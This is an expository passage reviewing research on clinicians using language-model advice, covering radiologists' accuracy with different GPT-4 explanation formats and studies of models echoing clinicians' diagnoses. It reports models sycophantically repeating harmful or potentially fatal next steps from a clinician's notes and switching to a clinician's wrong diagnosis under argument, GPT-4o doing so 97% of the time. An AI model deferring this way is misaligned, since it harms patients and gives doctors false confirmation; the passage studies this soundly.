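Clinicians in several earlier studies found little use for charts of features or heatmaps. A language model can instead explain its diagnosis in words that a doctor could check against the case. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without a language model or with one of three formats of advice from GPT-4:

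- A single diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- A differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses. It gave five in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- A chain-of-thought explanation, which set out the reasoning towards one diagnosis step by step.

Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. GPT-4 made the errors itself, and the researchers did not correct them. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

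| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no model (95% interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanation produced a significant gain over working without the model. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7.

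The last two columns show how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own. When GPT-4 was right, this is essentially their accuracy. When it was wrong, this gives only an upper limit on their accuracy, since a radiologist could reject GPT-4's diagnosis and choose another wrong one. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, that limit was 20 to 37% with the list of five, about 70% with step-by-step reasoning, and 69 to 75% with a single diagnosis.

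Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis, which came with hardly any explanation. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and about as often or slightly less with the single diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have made some of them hesitate, unless they had already recognized the diagnosis from the image.

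Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked for step-by-step reasoning than when asked for a single diagnosis. That case could account for at most 4.5 of the 7.2 points, even if about 90% of radiologists got it right with the correct advice and none would have without it.

The researchers ran two further analyses to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. It had no significant advantage when they included only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out cases where the format may have mattered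 most.

The poor result for the list fits the sepsis experiment, in which a single recommendation also produced better decisions than a list of options to avoid. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. This might not explain why they so often chose the first item when it was wrong. The list's first diagnosis was also wrong in more cases than the other formats' answers were, and some of these errors may have been harder to recognize. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189.

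Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, much as physicians had rated the two kinds of X-ray explanation.

### How a doctor's mistake can come back as agreement

In an invented example, Dr Lee sees a 58-year-old woman who is tired, has gained weight and has lost interest in her hobbies. Dr Lee suspects depression, so when she asks a language model for help, she describes the low mood in detail and leaves out that the patient always feels cold, which might have pointed to an underactive thyroid. She also tells the model that she thinks the patient is depressed. The model's reply lists depression first and cites the tiredness and loss of interest as support.

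Dr Lee supplied both the diagnosis and the evidence, so the assistant's agreement is not an independent second opinion. A colleague who examined the patient might have noticed that she was wearing a coat indoors. If Dr Lee becomes more confident and asks which antidepressant to prescribe, the conversation will already contain the diagnosis twice, and the next answer will probably build on it. This can happen even when nobody is careless.

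Lopez and colleagues call the model's part in this "content steering", meaning that a clinician's diagnoses or plans appear in the model's later answer more often than if the model had worked alone. They measured it by giving models the same case with and without a clinician's notes and telling the models to analyze it independently. With an expert's notes, the share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For recommended next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

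More agreement with an expert is often an improvement, but the clinician cannot tell from the answer whether the model reached the diagnosis independently.

#### Harmful next steps

Lopez and colleagues also gave the models notes that recommended next steps an inexperienced clinician might suggest and left out the correct diagnosis. Expert clinicians graded the potential harm of each step. The researchers ran every case 20 times and recorded which harmful steps reappeared in at least one of a model's answers.

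| Model | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Possible death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

The "high reasoning" setting makes the model do more intermediate work before it answers. The percentages are higher than the risk in a single conversation, because a step counted even if it appeared in one of 20 answers. Some of the steps would also have appeared without the clinician's notes. For the Gemini 3 Pro models, the notes raised the overlap with the clinician's harmful steps by at most half a percentage point, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o.

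The model's answer would be most dangerous if a doctor doubted such a step and the repetition removed that doubt. Lopez and colleagues simulated the clinicians, so they measured what the models wrote but not what doctors would do after reading it.

#### What agreement is worth after an argument

Simulated clinicians then argued against each model's diagnosis. They argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o changed to the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong. The GPT-5 versions with reasoning changed only about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and about 6% of the time when the clinician was wrong.

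These rates show how much a doctor can learn when a model changes its answer. Suppose a doctor and a model name different diagnoses, one of the two is correct, and the doctor considers them equally likely. She argues for hers and the model switches. With GPT-4o, the probability that she is right should rise from 50% to

100 / (100 + 97) ≈ 51%.

GPT-4o's agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence, though it may feel reassuring. If GPT-5 agrees with the clinician, the probability that she is right should rise to about 27 / (27 + 6), or 82%. But GPT-5 would usually stick to its own diagnosis, which is much weaker evidence. It did so about 73% of the time when the clinician was right and 94% when the clinician was wrong, so the probability that she is right should fall only to 73 / (73 + 94), or 44%.

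A doctor cannot easily guess how a particular model will respond. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted wrong arguments much more often when they included reasons (46% with reasons, 17% without), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted them less often (43% with reasons, 74% without). Training doctors to argue more carefully could therefore make one model more reliable and another less so.

### Reducing the effect of the doctor's notes

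Doctors can avoid some of this problem by asking the model before offering an opinion, although they still choose which facts to include. Lopez and colleagues tested other methods for doctors who do share their reasoning, including adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in it. Misleading notes had lowered the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The added statement removed this loss without reducing the benefit of notes from an expert.

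Doctors would not reliably add the statement themselves, because those who most need it are confident and wrong. Software could add it to every question automatically, since it did not make expert notes less useful in the simulations. But none of the three prompting methods the researchers tried consistently stopped GPT-5 from repeating steps that could lead to death. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these steps at least once without the methods, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

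Asking a model the same question many times worked better against the most dangerous steps. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 answers reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged over all models, while retaining 73.1% of the helpful steps from expert notes. The filter was much less effective for GPT-4o, which still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its answers. This kind of filter can remove occasional errors but not those a model makes nearly every time.

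### From diagnosis to antidepressant choice

The language-model trials described here tested diagnosis, not antidepressant choice. Perlis gave GPT-4 vignettes about antidepressant choice, but no clinicians used its answers. Evidence about other mental health professionals is also indirect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) warns that psychologists may follow wrong AI advice, but bases this partly on a trial with physicians.

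The results for next steps are probably a better guide to prescribing than the results for diagnosis, because several next steps can be reasonable for the same patient, as several antidepressants can. They also suggest a risk that an accurate answer won't prompt a doctor to question her usual choice. If she usually prescribes sertraline and asks whether it would suit her patient, a model can easily produce good reasons for it, since it suits many patients.

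She would reveal less of her own preference by asking which drugs to consider after an SSRI has failed, the question the clinicians in the co-design study most wanted answered. But if she forgot to mention that the patient has hypertensive heart disease, the model would have no basis for warning her about venlafaxine unless the software also gave it the patient's record.
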